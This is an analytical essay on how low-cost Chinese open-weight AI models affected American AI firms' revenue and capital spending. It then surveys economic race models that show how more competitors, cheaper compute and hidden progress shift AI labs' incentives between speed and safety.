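On the day of the 2025 crash, Daniel Ives of the investment firm Wedbush Securities predicted that no large American company would use DeepSeek to launch its AI infrastructure, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. A Morningstar analyst made a similar prediction about Chinese open-weight models after K3, but some American companies were already using them. The delivery company DoorDash used Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for less demanding ones. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to help cut costs, according to ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026).

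K3 also attracted individual users. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that the Kimi app had more than 930,000 downloads in the week after K3's release, three times as many as the week before. About 86,000 of them were in the United States. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, switched to K3 for many daily tasks within days.

Chinese models look dominant by volume but much weaker by revenue. Liu reports that in the month to August, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were Chinese, but Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. Low prices produce this pattern almost automatically, because a dollar buys more tokens. OpenRouter's customers can also change models easily, so they probably switch more than large companies with long contracts.

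Partial switching can still reduce a lab's revenue. An entrepreneur in Los Angeles told Liu that GLM-5.2 was as good as Claude for around 70% of his daily work. If a customer moved 70% of its output tokens from Sonnet 5 to GLM-5.2 at the prices above, its bill would fall by 39%, but Anthropic's revenue from that customer would fall by 70%.

Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek quickly. Zhao asked listed companies about it through two Chinese investor websites and received 925 answers. About 23% of those companies had already deployed DeepSeek, and another 32% planned to.

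### Capital spending kept rising

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spend more on data centres and chips than any AI start-up could. If they had concluded from R1 that AI needed much less computing, they could have cut their plans. Instead, Alphabet said within two weeks of the crash that it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. It eventually spent $91.5 billion.

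The four companies' combined capital spending rose by 62% in 2024, to $251 billion, according to Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (Platformonomics, 2025). It rose by 66% in 2025, the year of the DeepSeek shock. Epoch AI fitted a single curve to spending from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 and found growth of 72% a year. The fit doesn't test for a change in January 2025, but the annual totals show no slowdown.

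K3 appeared between the companies' April and July announcements. The table gives figures in billions of dollars. The earlier ones come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the later ones come from Fitzgerald (2026), also in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Company | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026, in April | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
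| Meta | 72.2 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 416.4 | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Alphabet raised its spending plan within a week of K3's release and said it was responding to demand. Amazon attributed its increase to rising memory costs, according to eMarketer's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. Some of the extra money was therefore buying more expensive parts rather than more computing. Microsoft attributed its October reduction to other companies delivering capacity late.

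These plans are slow to change. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. A company with contracts on that scale could not have cut its spending much within two weeks of K3. Spending in 2027 is therefore a better test of K3's effect, and all the signs so far suggest it will rise. In July, analysts expected the four companies to spend nearly $950 billion that year. By October, Fitzgerald thought $1 trillion was likely.

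### Does cheap AI destroy returns or create demand?

Investors have interpreted cheap models in two ways. The pessimistic view is that large training runs may not earn back their cost. A lab recovers the cost of a run by charging more for its model than the model costs to serve. If an open model of similar quality arrives, customers can leave and that extra profit disappears. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and the lab can earn extra profit only until a follower catches up. With a lead of 130 days, as Raschka measured for R1, the lab must earn about $7.7 million a day to recover the cost; with a lead of 64 days, it must earn about $15.6 million.

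On an optimistic reading, cheaper AI raises total demand for computing. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Total demand rises only if use grows by more than efficiency does. If a new model needs a fifth of the computing per task, for example, people must give it more than five times as many tasks. AI agents make such growth possible because a single request can set off hundreds of steps.

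Both readings can be true, because one is about companies that sell models and the other is about those that sell computing. If a lab cuts its price by reducing its profit margin, each task still needs as many chips as before. The lab may earn less while its customers use more computing.

The evidence clearly supports the optimistic reading for computing. Nvidia's financial year 2026 began on the day of the DeepSeek crash, and its revenue that year was $215.9 billion, up from $130.5 billion the year before. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and Microsoft's Azure revenue grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

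Demand might have grown just as fast without DeepSeek or Moonshot, since spending was already rising by more than 60% a year before R1 and models were becoming more useful at the same time. But the forecast behind the 2025 crash, that cheap training would soon shrink the market for chips, was wrong.

The pessimistic reading may still be right about profits. Companies' rising capital spending shows that they expect a return, but they may not have earned one yet. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. Alphabet's shares lost more than 7% in July 2026 after it raised its spending plan, and almost 13% on the day after its October results, though slowing growth in its search business contributed to the October fall. However, customers still spent more on American models in most categories, even when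 they used Chinese ones more, which suggests that a lab's extra profit does not disappear as soon as a follower matches its score.

### What thinner margins could do to safety

Share prices and model prices do not show what labs spend on safety, so any link between these prices and safety spending is an inference. For example, a lab with $100 million in sales that spends $40 million on serving its customers has $60 million left for research, training, safety and everything else. If it cut prices by 20% and sold the same amount, it would have $40 million left, a third less. To get back to $60 million, it would have to increase the amount it sells by 50%.

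For a lab in that position, safety work seems easier to cut than training, because a weaker next model would lose customers, while the public might not notice fewer tests for months. A lab that sells enough extra to make up for lower prices would not have to cut either. It might even have more to spend on testing, which costs about the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a million. Labs that rely on outside investors also have to worry that an entrant could lower their valuation before it takes any of their customers.

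How low-cost entrants change the value of leading depends on which customers they take. If open models soon match the leaders at everything, being first earns little, and in formal race models a smaller prize gives labs a reason to take fewer risks. The DoorDash arrangement suggests a different outcome, in which cheap models take the routine work and the best model keeps the hardest and best-paid tasks. A lab would then earn less from coming second but still earn a good deal from coming first, so it would have more reason to hurry even as its total profits fell.

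## What race models predict when a rival is added or costs fall

A race model is a mathematical game in which several developers each choose between going faster and taking more precautions. Its solution is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. These models can help us work out which way labs' incentives shift when another lab joins or computing gets cheaper, and under what conditions. We can't use them to estimate how likely a disaster is, because most of their numbers are assumptions.

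### More teams in a race where safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and much of the later work builds on this model. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team that lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.8 therefore gains 0.2 in score and accepts a 20% chance of disaster if it wins.

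A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the losers each get 1 − e, where e is their enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. A company that would earn almost nothing from second place has a high enmity even if it doesn't hate its rivals.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much a team can achieve by cutting corners. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point, which is enough to overtake almost any rival when μ is 1 but often too little when μ is 5, because teams' capabilities then tend to lie far apart.

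How adding a team affects the danger depends on what the teams know. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of n identical teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where the team wins, the chance of disaster also rises by ε. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), and if that exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, because each team is half as likely to win and its lower safety can cause a disaster only if it wins.

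If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety level s by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s exceeds Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or chooses complete safety if Δ/e exceeds 1. Adding teams makes this race more dangerous because it shrinks the average gap between the top two.

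The table applies these formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5.

| Probability of disaster | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, no capabilities known | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| μ = 1, own capability known | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| μ = 1, all capabilities known | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| μ = 5, no capabilities known | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| μ = 5, own capability known | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| μ = 5, all capabilities known | 10% | 14% | 22% |

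Adding teams usually increases danger, but in the fifth row it reduces danger. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team wins.

The table also shows that ignorance is the safest setting, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. Later work partly contradicts this. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a working paper which found that publishing capabilities usually lowers risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. Today's labs are somewhere between the second and third settings, since anyone can test their released models but not the ones they keep private.

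Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to give away part of any enormous profits. The losers value the donation to some degree, so the pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing and lowers the effective enmity. A low-cost entrant that competes away the winner's profits might have a similar effect. With public capabilities, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, going from three teams to five raises the risk from 53% to 67%. If enmity also fell to 0.3, the risk would be about 51%, slightly lower than before the new teams arrived.

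### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a new team doesn't draw resources away from the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead fixes the industry's total resources and varies the number of firms that share them. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry therefore moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

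The model also has a critical number of firms, below which they expect to gain from achieving AGI. If the number rises above that, they still race even though AGI then has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

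It can be rational for a firm to join a race even when doing so makes disaster more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that four firms are racing, with a 40% chance of a disaster in which every firm would lose 200, and that a safe win is worth 100. A fifth firm that stays out expects to lose 80. If it joins on equal terms and raises the chance of disaster to 42%, it expects to lose 84 from disaster and gain 11.6 from its one-in-five chance of winning if there is no disaster. Its expected loss is then 72.4, so it does better by joining, even though all five firms would be better off if nobody raced.

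*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, concluding that even a much larger catastrophe would not slow the race. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the comparison that determines when each one deploys. That conclusion is too strong for a firm whose own work noticeably raises the risk. In the example, the fifth firm would stay out if joining raised the chance of disaster above about 45%.

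Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical number. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on precautions, while above it they make a catastrophe more likely. If cheaper training acts like extra resources for every firm, its effect on safety would also depend on how many firms are already competing. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors do not claim to know which side of the critical number the industry is on.

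In this model, a new competitor's effect on risk also depends on its priorities. A government-backed project that put safety ahead of speed could make the race safer, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

### How much danger must a month's delay remove?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, considers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A higher share gets the lab to the end of this period sooner but leaves less time for safety research to accumulate.

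The model uses these quantities:

- N is the number of labs.
- V is the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard of a lab's work. Cumulative hazard, H, adds up the risk of catastrophe over the whole period, and the resulting probability is 1 − exp(−H).
- r is the monthly discount rate, the proportion of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later.
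- Π is the value of the prize, here for commercial leadership.
- B is the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins the prize, provided there is no catastrophe.
- κ is the contest sensitivity, which sets how much a head start helps. For small values, each month of lead raises a lab's odds against a rival by a proportion of about κ.

Suppose N labs are equally far along and one of them considers delaying its finish by a month. The delay would reduce the hazard from its own work by a fraction V. In the main version of Gan's model, each lab contributes 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the total would fall by V/N and the lab's expected payoff would rise by the same proportion.

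The delay reduces the lab's expected payoff in two ways. The payoff arrives later, which lowers its value by a proportion r. The lab also becomes less likely to win the prize, because its chance drops from 1/N by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying that drop by the prize, Π, and dividing by the lab's total expected payoff, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)Π/[N(Π + NB)].

The lab is indifferent when the benefit equals the two costs. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

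**V = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)**

The right-hand side is a threshold. The lab prefers to wait if another month would remove more hazard than this, and to hurry if it would remove less. If a common rule delayed every lab equally, the threshold would be only r, because no lab's chance of winning would change and the labs together would count the whole reduction in hazard.

Adding a lab raises both terms. Nr grows because each lab is responsible for a smaller part of the total danger and so gives less weight to the danger it creates. The contest term grows because each lab has one more rival to take the prize from. The fraction Π/(Π + NB) falls as N rises, but not by enough to offset the increase in N − 1.

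### What the numbers look like

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and the prize at 3B. For three labs, Nr is 0.75%. The prize is half of the industry's total value (3B out of 6B), so the contest term is 7.5% × 2 × ½, or 7.5%. Adding the two terms gives a threshold of 8.25% a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

| Labs | Nr | Contest term | Threshold for V | Computing put into capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
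|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs in the model always spend 5% of their computing power on safety, so they can put at most 95% into capability research. Four competing labs already reach that limit, so adding a fifth does not speed them up further.

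These figures are illustrative. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research, then chose κ to produce that result. The row for three labs therefore mostly reflects this assumption, and the model's own predictions are in the rows for two and four labs.

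The results are sensitive to the assumed danger. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, again choosing κ so that three labs put half their computing power into capability research. The threshold for three labs fell to 1.7% a month, and a common rule reduced the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed behaviour.

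Gan also tried to separate the two reasons for racing, which are the reward for arriving early and labs' failure to count all the hazard from their own work. With no reward for arriving early, three labs would put only 0.33% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 12%. Removing the reward closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but only 39% if labs already have to count all their own hazard. The share depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other. The average of the two figures is 65% in the main case and 44% in the lower-risk one.

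Safety spending is fixed in this model, but it is the main choice in the other two. Gan tested the restriction by making every lab use 25% of its computing power for safety. Racing labs responded by putting the rest into capability research. The risk still fell from 75% to 53.6%, though the labs' faster progress offset some of the benefit.

### When another lab doesn't speed up the rest

Gan's entry result depends on the assumption that the total hazard is the same however many labs there are, and that each of N labs is responsible for one-Nth of it. A new lab therefore makes every existing lab's work less dangerous. This helps isolate the effect of competition, but it is hard to see why Moonshot's arrival would make OpenAI's work safer.

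The alternative is to fix the hazard per lab. Gan gives each lab the hazard it had in a three-lab industry, and the condition becomes:

**V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB)**

The first term no longer changes as labs join, but the contest term does. With the same inputs, the contest term is 6.75% for two labs, 7.5% for three, 7.2% for four and 6.75% for five. It peaks at three because the prize stays the same size while more labs share the chance of winning it, so each lab's expected winnings shrink relative to B, the value it would lose in a catastrophe. Beyond three labs, a new rival therefore makes each lab slightly more willing to wait.

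The industry can still become more dangerous because there are more sources of hazard. If a fourth lab joined and all four kept half their computing power on capability research, total hazard would rise by a third and the probability of catastrophe would go from 75% to 84%. Because the labs slow down slightly, the actual increase is smaller. In all of Gan's calculations for one to five labs, total risk rose with each new lab, though inputs other than the ones he chose could give a different result.

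A lab may also wait so that it can learn from a rival's launch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch an AI product immediately or test it first. Launching early wins a larger share of the market and reveals to everyone whether the product is safe. A firm can withdraw an unsafe product, but only after it has done harm. Competition can push both firms to launch early even when their combined profits would be higher if both waited. But if testing is imprecise and the two products are likely to share the same faults, each firm may prefer to let the other launch first and see whether its product is safe. Fewer firms then launch early than would maximise their combined profits.

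Which effect is stronger depends on how dangerous the technology is. When it is unlikely to be unsafe, firms in the model race to launch. As that probability rises, they begin to hold back too much, and eventually nobody would launch early in any case. A race is more likely when rivals' technologies are similar, because launching early is most profitable when the rival's product would also have turned out safe and competed for the same customers. If low-cost entrants copy the leaders' methods or train on their outputs, their AI systems may well share the leaders' faults, which would make the entrants more like the similar rivals in the model than the independent ones.

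### A smaller prize, or a worse second place

A low-cost entrant might reduce the value of winning as well as add a competitor. Gan tested a smaller prize by lowering its share of total industry value from 0.50 to 0.25, which cuts the prize from three times B to B, while keeping three labs and the same κ. The threshold falls from 8.25% to 4.5%, capability research drops from 50% of computing power to 8.4%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 48.7%. Raising the share to 0.75 instead increases capability research to the 95% limit and the probability of catastrophe to 81.4%.

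A smaller prize can reduce racing by more than an extra lab increases it. Suppose, under Gan's original accounting, that a fourth lab joins and its low prices shrink the prize. The threshold stays at 8.25% if the prize falls from 3B to about 1.9B, a drop of about 37%. If the prize falls further, the four labs race less hard than the original three did.

This calculation leaves B unchanged, but cheap models may hurt a lab that comes second more than one that comes first if they take mainly routine work. If the prize for three labs stayed the same but B fell by half, the prize would be two-thirds of total industry value and the threshold would rise to 10.75%. That is above the threshold for four labs in Gan's table, so labs would again push research to the limit. The outcome depends on the ratio of Π to B, and falling share prices or profits don't show which has fallen more.

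Labs in the model also receive nothing until the takeoff is over, so lower prices for today's AI systems affect their behaviour only by changing what they expect to have at the end. The model doesn't cover a lab that has to cut its safety staff this year because an entrant took its customers.

### When computing gets cheaper

The low-cost entrants arrived partly because training costs fell, which also affects existing labs. Jensen and colleagues studied this with a model in which each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster harms every firm.

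Performance is p = B′X^β, where X is the computing power spent on performance, β determines how quickly performance grows with it, and B′ stands for the firm's efficiency. Safety depends on three things:

- α determines how quickly safety improves with the computing power spent on it.
- θ determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster.
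- A constant represents how productive safety research is in general.

If a firm doubles its spending on both performance and safety, the extra safety research multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^α, while the extra performance divides them by 2^(θβ). The odds improve overall if α is greater than θβ. The paper's main result follows from this. When firms are identical, cheaper computing makes disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it.

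In one of their examples, α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose a firm has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster and the price of computing falls to a quarter of its previous level. If the firm spends the same money in the same proportions, it gets four times as much computing power for each purpose, which doubles both performance and the contribution of safety research.

| θ | Before | Computing costs a quarter as much | Only performance costs a quarter as much |
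|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 85% | 74% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 74% | 59% |

The last column extends their formulas to a training method that achieves the same performance with a quarter of the computing power but does not help safety research. The chance of avoiding a disaster falls at every value of θ shown. This case is arguably closer to what DeepSeek and Moonshot did, since most of their savings came from better training methods rather than cheaper chips. Some of their methods also make models, and therefore safety tests, cheaper to run, so the real effect probably lies between the two columns. In practice, firms would also change how much they spend and how they divide it.

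Nobody has a good measurement of θ. Jensen and his co-authors think a steep conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely. They also mention a 2022 study by Anthropic researchers in which helpful and harmless language models improved with size at similar rates, which is a reason for some optimism. But that study measured whether a chatbot avoids harmful answers, and controlling a system more capable than its developers might become harder at a very different rate.

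### When only one firm's costs fall

A cost saving that reaches only one firm can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on its size. A small advantage can raise the risk, because the other firm may give up safety to keep up. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's own summary of the research, says such a race can be especially dangerous. But if one firm's computing becomes cheap enough, its rivals can barely compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety, so the probability of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%. This result assumes that the prize has a fixed size. A firm that wants the most powerful AI possible for its own sake might spend its savings on performance instead of safety.

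When the firms start out unequal, the effect of a cost reduction depends on which firm receives it. If safety conflicts strongly with performance, helping the weaker firm is worse than helping the stronger one, because it narrows the gap and gives both a reason to neglect safety. If the conflict is weak and every firm can cause a disaster, helping the weaker firm is safer, because a firm that is far behind takes too few precautions. Cheap training methods that mainly benefit weaker firms would therefore be harmful in the first case, which the three researchers consider more likely.

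The firms' attitudes to risk complicate this. Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster, and one firm believes that safety is extremely easy while the other knows that it is hard. It is then safer for the careful firm to have the lower costs, if their beliefs differ enough. But if the firms differ in how much they would lose from a disaster, it is often better to help the one with less to lose. With an advantage, that firm has less reason to cut corners, and the more careful firm doesn't give up much safety to catch up. A low-cost, careless entrant is therefore not always the worst firm to strengthen.

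Jensen and his colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of inputs, so they are observations about the model, not mathematical proofs. Their model also doesn't allow firms to enter or leave, so predicting the effect of new developers, perhaps the most obvious consequence of cheaper training, requires the other models.

### How a real low-cost entrant differs

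The firms in these models are mostly identical or differ in only one respect. A real low-cost entrant has far less computing power than the leaders, starts behind them, and learns from what they release.

The first two differences can lead to very different conclusions. If an entrant joined Gan's three level leaders and stayed 64 days behind them, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release, it would have a 22% chance of winning the prize with κ at 0.075. That is almost as high as the 25% for a fourth equal lab. If the entrant instead started level but had 5% of each leader's computing power, put the same share of it into research and learned nothing from the others, by Gan's formula it would take about 38 months to complete the takeoff instead of 18, and its chance of winning would be about 7%. This second entrant would give the leaders much less reason to hurry than the first.

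Which calculation is closer to the truth depends largely on how much followers copy leaders. Followers have stayed a few months behind on much smaller budgets, but they may not be able to keep this up if leaders keep their best models private during a takeoff. If followers learn from a leader's outputs, Gan's threshold also overstates what the leader loses by waiting, because the wait would delay them too.

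The models also differ on whether an entrant that never wins is dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can cause a disaster, so such an entrant matters only if it makes the leader cut corners. In Gan's model, every lab's work adds to the hazard. Neither model covers the misuse of open weights by people other than the developer. Publication also affects whether labs race. Gan finds that they would stop if every discovery reached all of them at once.

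Neither of the two usual ways of counting resources fits a small entrant. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among more firms, while Gan gives each new lab as much computing power as each existing one. DeepSeek and Moonshot brought some new money and talent into the field but also competed with other labs for scarce chips. The true effect on speed probably lies between the two models' predictions, and closer to zero if the entrant is small enough.

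Some research does allow for unequal positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard whose chances depend on the size of the lead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more readily when it gave them a chance to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, describes earlier work on racing as static games in which firms decide only once, whereas real labs can watch a rival's releases and change course.

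## How leaders and followers behave when the gap narrows

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that respond to each other's progress and shows when they would hold back without a government forcing them to.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard that can grow with the distance, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because AI that is already above the threshold stays dangerous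 until the threshold catches up.

A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α is greater than β. Each firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both earn more if they advance by the same amount.

The firms can simply race at all times. The alternative is a pacing strategy, which depends on a firm's position:

- A follower races until it catches up.
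- A leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, which may be zero, and then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. If it is on the threshold, it advances at speed g. If safety is too far behind, it never stops racing.
- Tied firms race while they are below the threshold and advance at speed g once they reach it. If they are a little above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting for safety would cost too much growth and leave them in danger for a long time anyway.

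The danger of racing determines which of these strategies can last. The two economists measure this danger by an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the real, changing risk.

| Effective hazard | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and tied firms can't keep pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
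| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two tied firms that race with two that pace. Profits grow at a rate of α − β when both race and g(α − β) when both pace. If the hazard is smaller than the difference between these rates, racing is worth more even after accounting for the risk of disaster.

The upper cutoff is the hazard above which a leader slows down even if its rival never does. By staying on the threshold for a while, the leader avoids the hazard but gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its own profit, so the cutoff is (1 − g)α.

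Between the cutoffs, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9, between cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The leader is on the threshold and the follower is slightly behind. Racing is worth 0.345 to the leader for each unit of its current profit rate. If the leader slows until the follower catches up and the follower keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340. If the follower also paces after catching up, the same formulas give 0.370. Slowing down therefore leaves the leader better off only if the follower will slow down too once it has caught up.

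Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the danger is low enough, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety advances at nearly the maximum speed of AI development.

### Does a closer follower make the leader hurry?

In this model, a narrower gap makes the leader more willing to slow down, because a leader that waits loses its lead, and a small lead is worth less than a large one. In the example above, the leader earns 35% more than the follower. By the paper's formulas, pacing at once would beat racing forever as long as the leader earned less than about 2.4 times as much as the follower.

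In contrast, *Racing to the Precipice* finds that when capabilities are public, a closer runner-up pushes the leader to drop precautions. The results differ because its race ends with a single winner, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* two tied firms can keep earning profits indefinitely. A lab that expects one decisive breakthrough is closer to the first case, while one that expects to sell successive models for years is closer to the second.

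The result also depends on how profits respond to competition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a unit of progress raises a firm's profit by the same proportion however close its rival is. The earlier *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows the gain to depend on how close the rival is. In one example, two firms divide a market according to relative capability. A firm far ahead already has most of the customers, so further progress wins it few more, while a firm with an equally capable rival can gain many. With that example's values, a firm whose rival never started would stop developing at a capability of about 1.9. Two equally capable firms could continue to about 3.5, where the danger is nearly twice as high.

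So even the direction of a close follower's effect isn't settled. We would need to know how many customers change suppliers when one model pulls slightly ahead, and the switching data from OpenRouter and a few named companies are too patchy to estimate this.

Neither paper describes a follower quite like DeepSeek or Moonshot. In both papers, the leader and follower have the same top speed, so the follower can close the gap only if the leader slows down or stops. But Raschka's measure of the catch-up lag halved between R1 and K3.1 Pro while the leading labs kept releasing stronger models, so real followers have gained on leaders that were still advancing.

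A follower that can catch a racing leader would affect the leader's incentive to race in two opposing ways. The leader would eventually lose its advantage even if it raced, so it would lose less by waiting. But once the follower had caught up, it could also overtake, and the leader would have less reason to trust that both would then slow down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* leaves out several other features of low-cost entry. In its model, followers can't learn from the leader's outputs, and firms can't raise the safety threshold by doing safety research themselves. The model has only two firms, and only the more advanced one creates danger, so an entrant that stays behind adds none.

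### When rivals can't see each other's progress

Labs develop and use models internally before they release them. To represent this, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time. When the firm deploys them, its rival sees them, and they begin to earn profit and create risk.

The firms can sustain pacing here through a threat. Each advances at speed g until it sees the other go faster, and then races forever. But if a breach takes time L to detect, a firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can't win that lead back by racing, since both firms have the same top speed, so a longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

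The table applies the paper's formula to the earlier example, with a constant hazard. It gives the lag in doublings, where one doubling is the time a racing firm needs to double its profit if its rival stands still.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.25 doublings |
| 0.7 | 0.6 doublings |
| 0.8 | 1.0 doublings |
| 0.9 | 1.8 doublings |
| 1.0 | any length |

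Secrecy matters most when the hazard is moderate. At lower hazards, the firms prefer to race even with no lag, and at higher hazards, racing in secret is a bad choice even for a firm that is never caught.

These numbers don't convert directly into months for OpenAI or Moonshot, but the reasoning should apply to companies too, because it requires only a delay and some lasting benefit from a head start. Firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, track their internal progress. The model may understate the case for doing so, because it treats hidden AI as harmless until deployment and so leaves out accidents inside a lab.

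Open weights let everyone examine the model an entrant has released, but they don't show how fast the entrant is training the next one.

### Delayed news and distrust

*Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar conclusion about delay from different assumptions. In its model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Only further development is dangerous, so the hazard disappears once both have stopped.

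If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where the hazard outweighs the profit from advancing further while the rival stands still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and want to stop too.

The longer it takes for news that a firm has stopped to reach its rival, the greater the disadvantage of stopping first. The rival keeps pulling ahead, and the danger continues, until it finds out. If the average delay is long enough, in one possible equilibrium neither firm ever stops and disaster becomes certain. With shorter delays, the firms always stop eventually, though each would rather stop second. The average amount by which they overshoot the safe stopping point shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

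In a numerical example from the paper, a disaster occurs after one unit of time on average if firms race. Endless racing remains an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units to arrive, so even slow news can prevent the worst outcome when the danger is that great.

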